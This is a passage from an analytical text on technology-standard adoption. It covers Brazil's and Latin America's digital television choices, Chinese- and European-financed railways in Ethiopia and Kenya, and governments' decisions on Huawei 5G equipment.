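Existing equipment did not determine which standard governments chose either. Tech and Walters (2010), in *Digital Television Broadcast Adoption In Latin America*, expected governments to pick the successor to their analogue system, which would have meant ATSC for most of the region because it used the American NTSC system. But Colombia dropped American technology, and Brazil, which used its own variant of the European PAL system, turned to Japanese technology. Households needed a new television or a converter whichever system their government chose, so staying with the old supplier saved them little.

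### Brazil's choice in 2006

Brazil had more than 120 million viewers and a large industry making television sets. Its government set up a commission on high-definition television in 1991, and a few years later the broadcasters' association and the society of television engineers began their own study. The telecommunications regulator, Anatel, took over this work in 1998. Tests in 1999 and 2000 favoured ISDB-T, and Anatel recommended it. Globo, the largest television network, ran its own tests and also favoured ISDB-T because of its mobile reception.

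The Brazilian media scholar Valério Brittos objected that organisations linked to the broadcasters had done the testing. Even if every measurement was accurate, someone had to decide how much weight to give mobile reception, and the broadcasters had the most to gain from weighting it heavily.

President Fernando Henrique Cardoso left the decision to his successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who took office in 2003 and wanted a Brazilian system. The government considered developing one with China but had dropped the idea by mid-2003 for fear that China's huge market would absorb Brazil's, according to García Leiva's *The Introduction of DTT in Latin America*. It then promised 80 million reais for research and distributed 30 million among 22 consortia. Their main product was Ginga, software that runs interactive programs on a receiver. Brazil still needed a way to transmit the signal, but a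 new communications minister, Hélio Costa, a former Globo correspondent, gave up on developing one at home.

By then the foreign suppliers were bidding against each other. Tech and Walters report that an American government agency had set aside $150 million for American companies to invest in Brazilian information technology. Nokia, Philips and Siemens lobbied for DVB, arguing that its many users would keep receivers cheap. American diplomatic cables that Badillo Matos consulted describe European and Japanese offers to build a semiconductor plant.

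Brazil signed an agreement with Japan in April 2006, and in June President Lula decreed that Japan's ISDB-T standard would be the basis of a Brazilian system. Brazil added Ginga, software that runs interactive applications, and replaced the original video compression with MPEG-4, which was newer and more efficient. The modified standard is usually called ISDB-Tb.

The decree gave every existing station a free second channel so that it could broadcast in both analogue and digital during a ten-year transition. That left little room for new competitors. The stations could also broadcast to phones without going through the telephone companies, one of which, Telefónica, had backed DVB. García Leiva concludes that the decision clearly favoured the broadcasters. They had wanted ISDB-T since 2000, well before the agreement with Japan, so the Japanese offer probably mattered most to the government,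 which wanted something for Brazilian industry in return.

### What Japan delivered

Japan had offered to waive royalties, help finance the transition and train engineers, and had raised the possibility of a semiconductor factory. It did waive royalties, though only some of them, according to Tech and Walters. The Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state lender, made its first loan for Brazilian digital television in 2008, and Brazil's development bank also provided finance.

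Brazil did not get the factory. Writing in 2010, García Leiva found no real progress in semiconductor manufacturing. Brazil instead got a joint venture with Toshiba to design chips in Campinas. The investment was $4 million, according to Badillo Matos. A design office needs engineers and software, but not a factory's production equipment, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

Japan had promised only to consider a factory, so it did not strictly break its word. The commitments it kept, the loans and the royalty waiver, were cheaper. Borrowers repay loans, and without the waiver Japan might have earned no royalties in Brazil.

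Brazilians were slow to buy receivers. Broadcasts began in São Paulo in December 2007, before shops had affordable models that could run Ginga, and only 200,000 converter boxes had sold by the end of 2008. A year later, sales of receivers of all kinds had reached two million.

### How the standard spread

Brazil now had its own reasons to promote ISDB-Tb. Brazilian researchers had written part of it, Brazilian factories could export receivers for it, and a bigger market would make those receivers cheaper at home. By letting Brazil alter its standard, Japan had gained a second promoter with far more influence in South America than Japan had.

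For almost three years no other country followed. Then nine did so in two years. The table uses the dates that Badillo Matos gives.

| System | Adopters by 2012 |
|---|---|
| ISDB-Tb (10) | Brazil (June 2006), Peru (April 2009), Argentina (August 2009), Chile (September 2009), Venezuela (October 2009), Ecuador (March 2010), Costa Rica (April 2010), Paraguay (June 2010), Uruguay (December 2010), Bolivia (March 2011) |
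| ATSC (4) | Mexico (July 2004), Honduras (January 2007), El Salvador (April 2009), Dominican Republic (August 2010) |
| DVB-T (2) | Colombia (August 2008), Panama (May 2009) |

García Leiva dates a few of these decisions differently and counts Nicaragua as an eleventh adopter of the Japanese-Brazilian system.

Money from Japan and Brazil helped their television standard spread. Japan's state lender opened credit lines of $30 million through a bank in Peru and $40 million through a bank in Chile, both tied to imports of Japanese television equipment. Japan also gave equipment to public broadcasters in five countries. The largest sum Badillo Matos records is the $500 million in credit that Brazil promised Peru from the Brazilian development bank.

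In Chile, a university study had recommended DVB. It warned that ISDB receivers might cost more because fewer countries used them, but said Brazil's adoption could narrow the price gap. By the time Chile decided, Peru and Argentina had also adopted ISDB. The American embassy in Santiago reported that their decisions had influenced Chile as much as the technical factors had.

Uruguay adopted DVB in August 2007, but its broadcasters were still only running trials in 2010. Brazil offered Uruguay $40 million to change systems, and Uruguay switched that December. President José Mujica called the change a geopolitical decision, and García Leiva describes it as a way to avoid isolation.

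Argentina adopted a foreign digital television standard and then promoted it abroad. President Carlos Menem had chosen ATSC in 1998, partly to get ahead of Brazil, but the country never launched a service with it. In August 2009, Argentina announced its move to ISDB-Tb at a summit of South American governments, and by 2012 it had a $120 million contract to equip Venezuela's digital television.

### Why Colombia chose DVB-T

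When Colombia chose a system in August 2008, Brazil was the only country in the region using the Japanese one. DVB's promoters counted more than 500 million DVB receivers worldwide. A television set stays at home, so its owner gains little from having the same system as the country next door. Sharing a system helps mainly by making receivers cheaper, and buyers in Europe lower prices as much as buyers in Brazil do. Colombia's border with Brazil also runs through some of the least populated parts of the Amazon.

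Colombia's television commission chose DVB, the European system, after holding 13 public forums and comparing all four systems, including the Chinese one. Tech and Walters list its stated reasons: DVB receivers would be cheaper for a population with low incomes, the system suited the country's terrain, and it could carry many channels. The commission also compared what each side offered in cooperation and technology transfer. The European package included research funding, European Investment Bank finance, and investment by Nokia in research and development. The American side offered soft loans.

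The commission also hoped to lead the region. Its director, María Carolina Hoyos Turbay, said neighbouring countries were watching for Colombia's decision, but only Panama followed. Colombia kept DVB when Uruguay abandoned it. By then, switching would have cost Colombia more than it cost Uruguay, which had little equipment to replace. Colombia had been running official broadcasts since 2009 and commercial services in Bogotá since January 2010.

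### Scale, neighbours and politics

*Selection of standards for digital television* (Angulo, Calzada and Estruch, 2011) concludes that some governments chose a standard with industrial aims in mind, while network effects, economies of scale and relations with neighbours influenced others. Mexico clearly had an industrial aim, since its factories supplied about half of the televisions the United States imported. The paper also finds that technical arguments mattered only in the early years, before the leading countries had chosen.

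Economies of scale alone would have favoured DVB, the most widely used standard in the world. Yet Angulo and colleagues count only three Latin American countries that chose it, one of which must be Uruguay. Brazil's market was big enough to make ISDB-Tb receivers reasonably cheap, and the royalty waiver helped. DVB's price advantage may therefore have been small enough for credit and diplomacy to outweigh it.

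García Leiva puts more weight on changing relations between governments. At first the larger countries competed to attract investment and lead the region, and the trade bloc Mercosur had no effective way to agree on a common standard. Cooperation became easier once Brazil had chosen. García Leiva draws on the political scientists Philipp Genschel and Thomas Plümper's theory that cooperation takes hold if a small group can benefit from it without waiting for everyone else, and if its success makes staying outside less attractive. Brazil and a few neighbours could form such a group, and each new member left the remaining countries more isolated.

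The timing fits this account, since other governments joined in quick succession only after Peru did, even though Brazil's large market had existed since 2006. But the loans and gifts arrived in the same period, so we cannot tell from the dates how much each mattered. García Leiva leaves open whether the followers wanted a regional policy, shared Brazil's political outlook or wished to show independence from the United States and Europe. Ideology explains the choice of Venezuela, which ruled out ATSC from the start, better than that of Peru, whose free trade agreement with the United States had just come into force.

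### Brazil drops the Japanese system

On 27 August 2025 Lula, once again president, signed a decree that replaced Japanese transmission technology with ATSC 3.0, the successor to the American standard that Brazil had rejected in 2006. The new system is called TV 3.0 or DTV+. ATSC's *Historic Presidential Decree Sets Course for Future of Television in Hemisphere* (2025), a press release from the standard's developer, says Brazil took from ATSC 3.0 the radio signal, the method of packaging data, and the systems for video, audio, captions and emergency warnings.

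The SBTVD Forum, an association of Brazilian broadcasters, manufacturers and researchers, asked for proposals in 2020. It compared the candidates, including Japan's successor to ISDB-T, in laboratory and field tests, and recommended ATSC 3.0 in 2024. As in 2000, people close to the industry did much of the testing. Luiz Fausto, who was deeply involved in it, is now a vice-president of ATSC. This does not show that the tests were biased, but even a Brazilian government with no stake in any of the systems would have depended heavily on the broadcasters' judgement.

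Brazil had a political reason to avoid an American system. Weeks earlier, the United States had announced tariffs of up to 50 percent on Brazilian goods. *Lula assina decreto de TV 3.0 e revoluciona a TV aberta brasileira* (Moura, 2025) reports that the government made TV 3.0 part of "Brasil Soberano" (sovereign Brazil), its programme for responding to the tariffs. Ministers presented the new system as a matter of digital sovereignty even though its core was American.

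Japan's influence over Brazil's choice of television technology had lasted 19 years. Existing receivers cannot decode the new signal, so viewers would have needed new equipment even if Brazil had picked the Japanese candidate. This matches the adoption rule's description of a new generation that is incompatible with the old one. Japan's earlier loans and royalty waivers had secured only Brazil's previous decision.

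Brazil's government expects national coverage of the new signal to take up to 15 years, so many Brazilians could still be watching ISDB-T in the late 2030s. The decree gives stations an extra channel for the new signal, preferably in frequencies that television has not used before, so that they can broadcast in both systems. A country can therefore choose a new supplier long before it can switch off the old supplier's system.

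Brazil's neighbours must now decide whether to follow it again. ATSC's release names Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago as adopters of ATSC 3.0, and Canada, India and Mexico among the countries considering it. It names none of the South American countries that followed Brazil in adopting ISDB-Tb. Uruguay, which changed systems to avoid isolation, could again end up with a different system from Brazil's.

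Emergency warnings are the closest thing to a safety norm in ISDB-T and ATSC 3.0. Japan designed ISDB-T with earthquakes and tsunamis in mind, and it can carry a signal that switches on a television in standby. ATSC 3.0 also has a warning system. A country that adopts either standard gets the warning capability with it, but still needs an agency to issue warnings and receivers that respond to them.

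Brazil set its own rules in law for what viewers see on screen, and these would have worked just as well with the Japanese system. On the new receivers, channels become apps, and the decree requires their icons to follow the order of the old channel numbers. Public broadcasters get guaranteed places, and the app for government services comes first, although viewers can rearrange the icons.

### The rollout since

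Globo began broadcasting in the new TV 3.0 system in São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and Brasília on 11 June 2026, at the start of the football World Cup. *Kits da TV 3.0 já são vendidos por fabricantes nacionais* (Silva, 2026) reports that two Brazilian manufacturers, Intelbras and Aquário, were selling reception kits by then. *Globo comienza las transmisiones comerciales de DTV+ con la Copa del Mundo* (Prensario, 2026) calls the broadcasts commercial. Anatel calls them experimental and said in June that some technical specifications were not final, according to *TV 3.0 estreia com a Copa 2026, mas sem conversor definitivo* (Camargo, 2026).

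In July Brazil's communications minister said that the government was still making adjustments to TV 3.0 and had no date for reaching the whole country (Melo, 2026, *TV 3.0 passa por "ajustes" antes de lançamento oficial no Brasil*). The same month Anatel set priority frequency blocks for the new service in 12 states. It had to protect private radio networks that already held licences in part of the band (Bucco, 2026, *Anatel define por estado como TV 3.0 ocupará a faixa*).

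*Como está a implantação da TV 3.0?* (Silva, 2026) reports that people had bought an estimated 10,000 kits or more by late September. Brazil has more than 75 million homes with television. Even during the slow launch of ISDB-Tb, people bought 200,000 converters in the first year or so, though that service had final specifications.

The government may pay for many of the next receivers. On 27 October a group that Anatel coordinates approved a plan to give converters to about 910,000 low-income families in São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and the Federal District. Anatel's board had yet to approve it at that point. Jornal 24 Horas' *Anatel aprova investimento de R$ 1,6 bi para distribuição de conversores* (2026) puts the cost at 1.2 billion reais, or about 1,400 reais per family, including delivery and support. Money left over from Brazil's 5G frequency auction would pay for the plan. Industry estimates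 for the whole transition run to 11 billion reais, about $2 billion, according to The Brazilian Report.

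## Railways in Ethiopia and Kenya

A government that buys a railway adopts several compatibility standards at once. The gauge, tunnels, power supply and signals all have to suit the same trains, and most stay in place for decades. In the 2010s Ethiopia and Kenya each replaced a narrow-gauge line about a century old with a new one linking the capital to the sea. Chinese companies built both, with loans from the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), a state bank that finances exports.

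Ethiopia then hired a Turkish company to build a second line that joins the first. Chen (2021), in *Laying the Tracks*, compared the two lines using more than 40 interviews with contractors, railway staff and officials. The state-owned Ethiopian Railway Corporation managed both projects, so the buyer stayed roughly constant while the supplier and lender changed.

### One country, two suppliers

The first of Ethiopia's new lines runs from Addis Ababa towards the port of Djibouti. The government originally wanted European help to repair the old French-built railway. In 2009 the European Commission offered €50 million, which one of Chen's interviewees called "a peanut", and the repairs petered out around 2011. China Eximbank lent $2.49 billion for a new line on condition that Chinese companies build it. They used Chinese design standards, locomotives and signalling. Commercial service began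 in January 2018.

The second line starts at Awash, on the first line, and runs 392 kilometres north to Weldiya. Chinese companies competed for this contract too, but could not promise a loan from China Eximbank. The Turkish company Yapi Merkezi could bring finance, and won the contract in 2013. Turkey's export bank lent $300 million and the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lent $1.1 billion. Export credit agencies from several European countries, including Sweden and Denmark, supported purchases from suppliers in their own countries. The line follows European standards.

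Financing, *f* in the adoption rule, was the main factor in both contracts. Railway staff told Chen that China had been the only realistic source of money for the first line. About two years later, China was not offering money for the second, and Ethiopia bought European technology.

### Where the lines meet

Both lines use the standard gauge, so a train can physically run from one to the other, but their signalling systems are incompatible. A train needs far more distance to stop than its driver can see ahead, so equipment along the track sends a computer in the cab limits on how far and how fast the train may go, and the computer can apply the brakes. The first line uses the Chinese Train Control System and the second uses the European system, ERTMS, so a cab computer made for one cannot read instructions from the other.

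To run trains through the junction at Awash, the Railway Corporation has to link the two systems on the track, fit extra equipment to its Chinese locomotives and train staff to work under both sets of procedures. Chen found that the corporation was short of money for this work. It also lacked the transmission lines to power the second railway. "Even if we install everything, we cannot test it", one interviewee said. By late 2020 the track was complete but the line had not opened.

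The Chinese line also affected the design of the Turkish one. Yapi Merkezi's line was originally designed for European trains, which are smaller than the Chinese locomotives already running to Djibouti, so the specifications for its tunnels and curves had to change. This is an example of the switching cost *c*. Ethiopia could choose a new builder, new lenders and new signals, but a line that Chinese locomotives could not enter would have been cut off from the port. It makes sense that the tunnels had to be compatible but the signals could differ, because a railway can add signalling equipment later, while widening a finished tunnel is slow and very expensive.

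Signalling is a safety norm as well as a compatibility standard, since it is meant to prevent collisions. It came with the equipment, and a train without it can't use the line normally. Chinese railways normally have fences too, but trains can run without them, so the buyer could leave them out. Ethiopia did so along much of the Djibouti line to save money and avoid dividing communities. Trains then hit so much livestock that the operator cut their speed to 50 kilometres an hour.

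### The lenders' checks

The European lenders required the Railway Corporation to compensate people living along the second line for land and to make sure that those it moved had water and electricity. When the local government in Kombolcha could not pay for these services, the corporation had to find the money itself.

According to Chen, the lenders sent 12 supervisors to check the site every quarter. Credit Suisse also hired the London-based consultancy Arup to visit twice a year. In late 2018 Arup reported a serious problem with land compensation, and Credit Suisse threatened to cut off funding, which would have made it hard for the corporation to pay its contractors. The corporation appears to have fixed the problem.

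Section one's compliance rule, *d + π·m > k*, describes this case well. Regular visits raised the chance *π* of finding a breach, and the threat to stop payments made the penalty *m* large. Some railway staff complained that European norms were too strict for African conditions, which suggests that their benefit *d* would not always have covered the cost *k*.

China Eximbank took what Chen calls a hands-off approach to these matters on the first line, but it did care who supervised the builders. Ethiopia had chosen SweRoad, a Swedish consultancy, to check the work on its behalf. Under pressure from the Chinese financiers, it replaced SweRoad with CIECC, a Chinese company that charged substantially more. CIECC was also responsible for monitoring environmental management, and several interviewees suspected it of siding with the contractors.

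SweRoad's earlier supervision of the Addis Ababa light railway suggests what Ethiopia lost. That project also had a China Eximbank loan and a Chinese builder, China Railway Engineering Company, which later built part of the Djibouti line. When the builder ignored SweRoad's advice about one section of rail, SweRoad made the builder lay it again at the builder's expense. An independent supervisor could evidently enforce standards on a Chinese contractor on a Chinese-financed project, at least when the lender accepted such a supervisor.

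So the lenders' checks, rather than the trains, brought the social and environmental norms to the Weldiya line. Chen attributes the strict demands to Credit Suisse and the other European lenders, who had a bigger presence on site than the Turkish bank. Altering the line to take Chinese locomotives did not weaken the rules on compensation, and the builder's nationality does not explain the strict demands either.

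Two lines are weak evidence for a general claim about Chinese and European lending. Land compensation was less of an issue on the more rural Djibouti route, so a strict lender would have found fewer problems there. Ethiopia was also rushing to finish that line within a five-year plan, and by the second project its staff had learned to ask for more. For example, they wrote a training schedule into Yapi Merkezi's contract after training on the Chinese line fell short. Yapi Merkezi also worked in English, which made its documents easier to check. The lender, builder, supervisor and date all differed between the two lines, and comparing them with the light railway isolates only one of these factors. Chen finished the fieldwork in January 2019, so it covers the second line's construction but not the safety of its operation.

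The lenders that supervised more closely were also stricter about repayment. When Ethiopia ran short of foreign currency in 2018, China let it postpone a year of payments without penalty and then extended the loan by ten years or more. Ethiopia kept paying its European lenders throughout because they would have imposed heavier penalties, according to a policy brief from the Johns Hopkins research group SAIS-CARI (2021). A finance ministry choosing between such lenders might well accept weaker supervision in return for more flexible repayment.

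### Kenya's loan agreements

Kenya's terms are easier to examine because the government published them in November 2022, under a new president. His predecessor, Uhuru Kenyatta, had promised a reporter a copy in December 2018. The two main loans, which China Eximbank made in May 2014, paid for most of a $3.8 billion railway from Mombasa to Nairobi. The *Preferential Buyer Credit Loan Agreement* (2014) provided $1.6 billion at a fixed 2 percent, and the *Buyer Credit Loan Agreement* provided another $2 billion at 3.6 percentage points above a floating market rate.

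The clauses that matter for lock-in are in these loans and an earlier purchase contract, Kenya Railways Corporation's *Supply and Installation of the Facilities, Locomotives and Rolling Stocks* (2012).

| Subject | Clause | What Kenya accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Commercial loan, 1 and 5.2 | China Road and Bridge Corporation (CRBC) builds the line, and the lender pays it through an account at the lender's own bank |
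| Procurement | Preferential loan, 2.5 | Goods, technology and services bought with the loan come "from China preferentially" |
| Equipment | Supply contract, 3.3 and 3.4 | The Chinese standard applies to signalling, power supply, locomotives and wagons |
| Contract changes | Commercial loan, 3.1 and 12.3 | No cancellation, and no material change without the lender's consent; minor technical changes are exempt |
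| Guaranteed freight | Commercial loan, 12.1 and 12.2 | A long-term contract guarantees the railway a minimum tonnage, and customs clearance at an inland depot in Nairobi is mandatory |
| Default | Commercial loan, 14.1 and 14.2 | If Kenya weakens the freight policies without consent, the lender can demand immediate repayment |
| Disputes | Commercial loan, 15 | Chinese law applies, with arbitration in Beijing |

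Kenya had already accepted the Chinese standard in the supply contract, 19 months before the loans. That contract would take effect only once a Chinese lender had agreed to finance it. CRBC had carried out the feasibility study and preliminary design free of charge between 2009 and 2011, and Kenya later applied for a loan to build that design.

The loans then made that decision hard to reverse. Kenya could adjust a technical detail without permission, but replacing the Chinese signalling or locomotives would have meant rewriting a $1.15 billion contract, and the lender could have refused. The clauses on contract changes therefore protected the supplier more than they protected the standard. A future extension could in principle use other equipment, but that equipment would have to work with what Kenya had already bought.

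China Eximbank did control some parts of the project. Under the preferential loan, it approved the design and construction subcontracts before paying out any money. An authority or consultant it chose had to approve the revised design before the third instalment, and the bank required a satisfactory plan for running the railway before the fifth. Kenya also had to give the bank's loan officers long-term visas to supervise the spending.

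Credit Suisse used much the same tools in Ethiopia: inspection, approval and the power to withhold money. But neither Kenyan loan sets any condition on resettlement, land compensation or environmental damage, beyond requiring a lawyer's report on the project's legal risks in Kenya. Kenya's own laws still applied. China Eximbank used its leverage to protect the contract and its money. A lender can choose to attach a safety norm to a tied loan, whether the loan is for a railway, a telecom network or, more recently, American AI systems.

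### Guaranteed freight

The most intrusive terms concerned freight, because the railway had to earn enough to help repay the loans. In September 2014 the Kenya Ports Authority, which owns the port of Mombasa, signed a "take-or-pay" contract with Kenya Railways, promising a minimum tonnage each year and payment for any shortfall. *How Africa Borrows From China* (Brautigam, Bhalaki et al., 2022) puts the minimum at 6 million tons in 2020, rising to 7.58 million in 2022. In the first half of 2020, during the pandemic, the port sent 1.98 million tons instead of 3 million.

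In August 2019, the authorities ordered all imports bound for Nairobi and beyond to go by rail, in order to fill the trains. Nyabiage reported in *China rail loan terms behind Kenya ban on road freight, deal shows* that the guarantee was behind the order. Importers could no longer choose lorries for this freight. The order created a stronger lock-in than the signalling did, because it bound companies that had never bought a train. But President William Ruto withdrew it when he took office in 2022, although the loan agreement gave the lender grounds to object.

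Many Kenyans feared that China could seize Mombasa port if Kenya fell behind on its payments. Brautigam and colleagues examined the contracts and concluded that the port was never collateral and that the Ports Authority's obligation was to pay for unused freight capacity. They also point out that take-or-pay contracts, special revenue accounts and waivers of sovereign immunity are common in commercial project finance, so their presence here is not evidence of a Chinese trap. Their argument about the port is persuasive, but the terms are no less binding, and the clauses requiring Chinese goods benefit Chinese exporters in a way that a revenue guarantee does not.

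### What Kenya renegotiated

A separate contract hired Afristar, a Chinese company related to CRBC, to run the railway for ten years from 2017. Kenya paid Afristar more than $10 million a month, while the line earned only $110 million in all of 2020, according to HKUST's *Belt and Road Initiative*. Legislators heard that Kenya had fallen about $380 million behind on the fees.

The contract allowed a review after five years, and Kenya used it to negotiate an early end. International Railway Journal's *Kenya Railways to end SGR contract with Afristar* reported that Kenyan staff would take over all operations by May 2022, but the handover was still unfinished in 2025. By then Kenya Railways had taken over 98 percent of operations and moved the deadline for the rest to December, according to Mwanaspoti's *Kenya postpones full control of SGR operations again to December 2025* (2025). Formally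 ending the contract was much quicker than replacing the people who knew how to run the system, just as David's typists were harder to replace than their keyboards.

Kenya also got easier loan terms. In October 2025 it converted its three railway loans, including a 2015 loan for an extension to Naivasha, from dollars to yuan, and expected to save about $215 million a year (bne IntelliNews, *Kenya converts $3.5bn China Exim railway loans into yuan, saving $215mn annually*, 2025). The new interest rate is 3 percent, Kenya will repay no principal for four years, and the final payment moves from 2035 to 2040.

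The change of currency mattered less than the lower interest rate and longer repayment period. AidData's *Kenya's switch to Chinese RMB denominated-debt was a restructuring in disguise* estimates that a similar deal would save Ethiopia roughly $778 million in today's money on its railway debt, compared with about $169 million from switching to a yuan benchmark alone.

Kenya thus loosened the freight rule, the operating contract and the repayment schedule within twelve years of signing the first loans. It still uses Chinese locomotives, signals and spare parts. The financial lock-in was negotiable because the lender preferred slower repayment to a default, but a new contract cannot make a locomotive compatible with different signals.

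### Did China plan to export its standards?

There is good evidence that China intended its railway standards to spread. Chen describes a Chinese strategy of exporting the whole supply chain, so that a contract to build a railway also brings orders for Chinese rails, locomotives and maintenance. One interviewee called this *zhongguohua*, or making the railway Chinese. Around 200 Ethiopian railway staff went to Tianjin for training in 2015, and the first professors at Addis Ababa's railway institute had studied at a Chinese university. People tend to recommend the system they trained on. Indonesia's Jakarta–Bandung high-speed line, which opened in 2023, also combines Chinese loans, builders and technical standards.

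But East African governments had adopted the gauge, the most visible of these standards, for their regional network in 2004, years before CRBC made its proposal. In Kenya, a local industrialist introduced CRBC to the president. This looks more like a company pursuing a sale, with a state bank ready to help, than a Chinese government plan to standardise East Africa's railways.

African governments also bargained, sometimes successfully. When the Chinese contractors offered Ethiopia diesel trains, it insisted on electric ones to use its hydropower. It split the Djibouti line between two Chinese companies to make them compete, which may help explain why the line cost substantially less than Kenya's. Chinese operation of the line was also partly an Ethiopian demand. Some of Chen's interviewees said that Ethiopia had refused to accept the finished line unless the builders stayed on to run it.

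Ethiopia got its way on electricity but not on its preferred supervisor, and it had no choice of signalling on the first line. It could change only the features that did not threaten Chinese sales. To get a different standard, it needed a different lender, which it found for the second line. Chinese companies and banks did intend to sell a complete Chinese system, even though Ethiopia could bargain over parts of it, and they succeeded where no one else would pay for an alternative.

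Since then China Eximbank has become more cautious. It withheld funding for a Chinese-built extension north of Weldiya until the Djibouti line proved successful, and it declined to finance Kenya's line as far as Uganda. In 2023 Uganda cancelled a $2.2 billion contract with a Chinese company for a railway from Kampala to the Kenyan border, as DW reported, and the next year it hired Yapi Merkezi, which had already brought European signalling to Tanzania. If the Ugandan and Kenyan lines ever meet, their engineers will probably face the same problem as Ethiopia's at Awash.

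## Huawei networks and the choice of supplier

Mobile operators buying 5G networks had more freedom than Kenya did when it bought a railway, because the suppliers all built to one standard. Huawei and ZTE of China, Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea all follow 3GPP's specifications, so a phone works on any of their networks. A country therefore loses no roaming by buying from a different company than its neighbours do. In the adoption rule, the benefit from neighbours, *b·n*, is the same for every supplier and cancels out.

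That leaves quality, price, financing, switching costs and security. Governments have argued since 2018 about whether China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on a country or shut down its network.

### How a shared standard still locks buyers in

The standard covers the signal between phone and mast and the main links inside the network, but not everything inside a base station. A base station has a radio unit near the antenna, which sends and receives the signal, and a baseband unit, which converts the signal to and from data. Each manufacturer connects the two in its own way. *There Is a Solution to the Huawei Challenge*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, compares this to the time when a computer, its monitor and its printer had to come from one company.

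Operators can still divide a network between suppliers. Ireland's largest operator gave Huawei a major 5G contract but used Ericsson for the core, the central computers that identify subscribers and route their traffic. Connecting one company's radio to another's baseband unit is much harder.

Older equipment narrows the choice further. *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe Revisited* (Rühlig 2025) reports that most European operators built their first 5G networks on top of 4G ones. A phone on such a network connects through 4G and adds 5G for speed, so the two sets of radios have to coordinate constantly. This works best when one company made both. An operator that had Huawei 4G radios and wanted Ericsson 5G radios often had to replace the 4G ones too, which raised the switching cost *c*.

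The operator also depends on its supplier after the sale. Rühlig points out that the supplier usually maintains the network, and it writes the software updates too. Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest operator, feared losing this support if American export controls cut Huawei off from components, so it signed a contract with Huawei for a stockpile of spare parts in Europe.

Lock-in is weakest when operators are replacing equipment anyway. Two of Denmark's three 4G networks used Huawei equipment, and both operators changed supplier when they upgraded to 5G, according to Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that favours removing Chinese equipment. Germany did not take that opportunity, and Chinese companies supply about 60 percent of its radio network. Rühlig expects that share to hold until at least 2028.

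### Loans from China and a counter-offer from Washington

Huawei usually charged at least 30 percent less than its competitors, according to the Center for American Progress, and Chinese state banks often lent its customers the money. The think tank found 99 such loans in 46 countries between 1997 and 2019, worth just under $14.8 billion. In one, China Development Bank lent $1 billion to América Móvil, a private Mexican operator. The researchers could find interest rates for 32 of the loans, and half of those rates were 2 percent or less. Some customers reportedly had up to three years before their first payment.

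The average network loan was about $150 million, while Kenya's two main railway loans came to $3.6 billion. China could therefore finance networks in many countries for the price of a few railways.

The United States had no large manufacturer of 5G radio equipment to support, so it paid to keep Chinese suppliers out instead. In January 2021 its development lender, the International Development Finance Corporation, signed a framework agreement with Ecuador for up to $2.8 billion. The money would help Ecuador pay off debts to China, and in return Ecuador would exclude Chinese suppliers from its telecom networks. That March a major Ecuadorian operator chose Nokia.

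The offer was worth almost a fifth of all the Chinese lending the Center for American Progress had counted. It was an expensive way to influence one small market, and the operator might have picked Nokia anyway. But the offer also gave Ecuador's government refinancing, which it wanted more than radio equipment.

### A study of 70 governments

*The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) tested which countries resisted Huawei. It placed the 70 largest economies apart from the United States and China on a four-point scale, based on news reports mostly from the year to 15 October 2021. Eighteen countries were using Huawei without apparent restrictions (1), 23 were open to it (2), 23 had considerable restrictions or operators that avoided it (3), and six had banned it (4).

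The gap between 1 and 2 on such a scale may not equal the gap between 3 and 4, so an ordinary regression would be misleading. Christie and colleagues used ordered logit models instead. These assume that each country has an unobserved level of resistance to Huawei:

*R = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε*

Each *x* is a characteristic of the country, such as the number of American troops it hosts, each *β* is the weight of that characteristic, and *ε* stands for everything else. Cut points divide *R* into the observed categories, so a country whose resistance passes the last cut point has a ban. The weights and cut points are the ones that best fit the data.

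They ran a separate model for each of three explanations. The model based on reliance on American security worked best. The table shows the probabilities that model predicts when one characteristic changes and the others stay at their averages.

| Country's tie to the United States | Full use of Huawei | Full ban |
|---|---|---|
| No alliance or partnership | 41% | 2% |
| Alliance or partnership | 20% | 6% |
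| Fewest American troops | 44% | 2% |
| Most American troops | 5% | 25% |
| No American arms imports | 31% | 4% |
| Highest share of American arms imports | 8% | 18% |

Countries with larger economies and military budgets were also more likely to resist Huawei, perhaps because they could better withstand Chinese retaliation. Countries that bought a larger share of their imports from China were somewhat more accepting. Exports to China, trade with the United States, and distance from Beijing had no significant effect.

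The published table of coefficients warrants some caution because it lists five cut points, while a four-point scale has only three. Five would fit the six-point scale that Christie and colleagues used as a check, and they say that scale gave substantially the same results.

A larger problem is that the categories sometimes reflect announcements more than the equipment in the networks. The study puts Germany in category 3 on the grounds that a 2021 security law made it very difficult for Huawei to take part in 5G. Rühlig describes the same law as a way of postponing the decision, and Huawei kept its place in German networks. Spain is also in category 3, because its largest operator had signed contracts with Ericsson and Nokia. Yet El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei mientras que España decide* (2026) names Germany and Spain as the two EU countries most exposed to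 Chinese suppliers.

The study also cannot show that American protection caused governments to reject Huawei. A government that already fears China has reason both to buy American weapons and to avoid Chinese networks, and this may well be true of Japan and Australia. Many American allies are also rich countries in Europe, where Ericsson and Nokia are based and the EU was advising against risky suppliers. The study tests each explanation in a separate model, so the results for alliances are not adjusted for a country's wealth or its trade with China.

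None of the models includes Chinese loans or the amount of Huawei equipment a country already had. These are *f* and *c* in the adoption rule, so we cannot tell from the study whether security ties outweighed them.

Individual cases also show that countries under American protection could still choose their supplier. Kuwait and Qatar host important American bases, and the Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States, but all three were using Huawei freely. Vietnam, which has no such treaty, avoided it. Germany hosts more American troops than any other country in Europe. The American ambassador threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Berlin over Huawei, but Rühlig writes that the threat turned out to be empty.

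### Costa Rica, Malaysia and Hungary

Costa Rica excluded Huawei with a rule that does not name it. A decree of August 2023 limits 5G suppliers to companies from countries that have joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime that China has not joined. A ransomware attack had crippled much of Costa Rica's government the year before, and the United States had responded with $25 million for cybersecurity. The government therefore had its own reason to worry about security, as well as a reason to listen to Washington. But a country's membership in the convention is weak evidence of how well its companies write software.

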